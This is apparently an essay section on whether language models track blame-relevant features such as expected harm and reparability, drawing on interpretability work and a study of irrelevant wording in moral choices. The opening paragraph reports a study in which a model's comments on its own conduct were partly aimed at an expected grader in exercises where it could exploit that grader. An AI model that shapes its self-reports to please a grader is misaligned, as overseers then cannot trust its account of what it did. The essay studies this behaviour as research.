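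In post-training, a model's actions do have consequences of a kind, because they receive a score. But the score may depend on a grader's judgment of the work. Anthropic tested this on a version of Mythos 5 in programming exercises where the model might be able to exploit the grader. When the researchers suppressed the model's representation of being graded, it became less likely to flag minor decisions as judgment calls, advertise its good conduct or declare that it had followed the instructions. A model's comments on its own actions can therefore be partly a response to an expected grader, which makes them poor evidence of how it evaluates those actions.

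#### Sensitivity to irrelevant wording

A state that tracks expected harm should not change because of an unpleasant smell. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) tested whether such irrelevant details change models' moral choices. They collected 30 short texts and 30 images, divided equally into pleasant, neutral and unpleasant ones. The texts described things like a picnic, getting ready for work or a foul smell. The researchers left out extreme events, such as a death in the family, because these might excuse someone from their usual duties.

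In one test, each prompt contained a text followed by the word "Later" and a moral choice. The model might read about a foul smell and then choose between helping and ignoring the victim of a hit-and-run. The test used Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 4B and GPT-4.1. In difficult dilemmas, adding a text changed the probability of choosing a given action by 10 to 21 percentage points on average, depending on the model and the kind of text.

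In cases with a clearly better option, unpleasant texts lowered Llama's probability of choosing it by an average of 30 points compared with no text. Most of that drop came from having any unrelated story in the prompt, since the largest drop in any model was 9 points when unpleasant texts were compared with neutral ones. The emotional tone mattered more in questions about other people's everyday behaviour, where unpleasant texts raised Gemma's probability of answering "It's wrong" by 48 points compared with no text and by 53 points compared with neutral texts.

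Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably help, and it made two of them more sensitive to it. Letting Qwen3 4B reason first made little difference. In one case, it reasoned that an earlier experience with an untidy roommate might have put the user in a bad mood. Shaw and colleagues acknowledge that what counts as morally irrelevant is partly subjective. A bad mood is relevant if the model is predicting what a person in the story would do.

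The shifts were consistently smaller in GPT-4.1, by far the most capable of the four, so they may be smaller still in current models. Human judgment may not be steady either. Shaw and colleagues cite studies in which people were more helpful near pleasant smells and less helpful near a noisy lawnmower. Their own experiment measured verdicts and choices, not estimates of harm, so a model could have judged the victim's injuries equally serious every time and still changed its answer.

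A researcher could test the features themselves by placing the foul-smell story before the disk-space task and measuring both the agent's estimate of the loss and its choice. If the choice changed but the estimate didn't, the story would have affected something other than expected harm. Wording could also matter more directly. The agents that acted more freely when given an undo tool may have been responding partly to the phrase "cannot be undone".

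#### Guilt that lasts

Darin Strauss felt guilty for decades about the classmate he had killed, but no experiment has shown anything comparable in a language model. Sofroniew and colleagues looked for a lasting emotional state and found no clear one. The guilt pattern in Mythos Preview became active while the model was considering how to empty the files. A model can reread the record of what it did, but if a long task pushes that record out of the text it can read, any guilt-like response may disappear, along with the tendency to repair the harm.

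### Is the tracking borrowed?

These differences suggest an argument that a language model doesn't really track blame-relevant features and only echoes human judgment:

1. A language model learned its representations of directness, reparability and expected harm from human text.
2. In human text, these features come mixed with moral verdicts.
3. A representation learned from this mixture tracks people's verdicts, not the features themselves.

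The first premise is mostly true of general knowledge, such as the fact that deleted files can be hard to recover, but not of the particular facts an agent needs. For example, the agent has to check the server to find out whether a folder has a backup. Agents also learn by attempting tasks and receiving scores.

The second premise is true of much text, but not all. Software manuals explain which commands are permanent without condemning anyone for using them, and people write about shredding old letters, cutting hair and baking cakes without condemnation. A model that predicted criticism after every irreversible act would predict such text badly, so training favors separating permanence from condemnation. OLMo-3's refusals suggest that some separation exists, but the dual role of the "unsafe and risky code" pattern suggests that it is incomplete.

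The usual reply to the third premise is that a state's origin does not determine what it does now. For example, a trainee doctor may learn to recognise dangerous moles from photographs labelled by other doctors. If she then judges a mole by its colour and outline, and notices when a label is wrong, she is tracking the danger rather than the labels. Mythos Preview gives this reply some support, because the effects of individual patterns often changed during post-training, which makes a pattern's original role an unreliable guide to its present one.

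But the reply is incomplete, because whether a system tracks a feature also depends on how it acquired the state it uses. A critic can argue that what people condemn has shaped the model's representation of permanence, just as the spam filter learned what users called junk rather than what was fraudulent.

What a representation tracks depends on what it was useful for in training. Representing a deletion as permanent helps a model predict that the file will still be missing later in a story. In post-training, it could help an agent avoid destroying something the task requires. In both cases, training would preserve the representation because it varies with permanence. But the same representation would also help a model predict that the other characters will be angry, so training could easily preserve it both because it varies with permanence and because it varies with condemnation.

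Nobody can trace these influences through trillions of words, but a researcher can test for them by reversing the usual associations. Suppose an agent reads in a server's documentation that the "delete" command keeps a copy for 90 days, while the "archive" command keeps nothing because the archive storage has been disconnected. An agent that tracks reparability would hesitate before archiving, while one that relies on how people usually write about these commands would hesitate before deleting. The researcher could also include a folder of old insults that everyone wants permanently gone, to see whether the agent's representation of permanence stays active when nobody would object.

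An agent that handled all these cases correctly would be tracking reparability, even though it learned the concept from people. It would still rely partly on human writing to estimate expected harm, for example to know that a lost photo album usually matters more than a lost log file. A new employee relies on colleagues for much the same knowledge and can still estimate how much harm a particular deletion would do.
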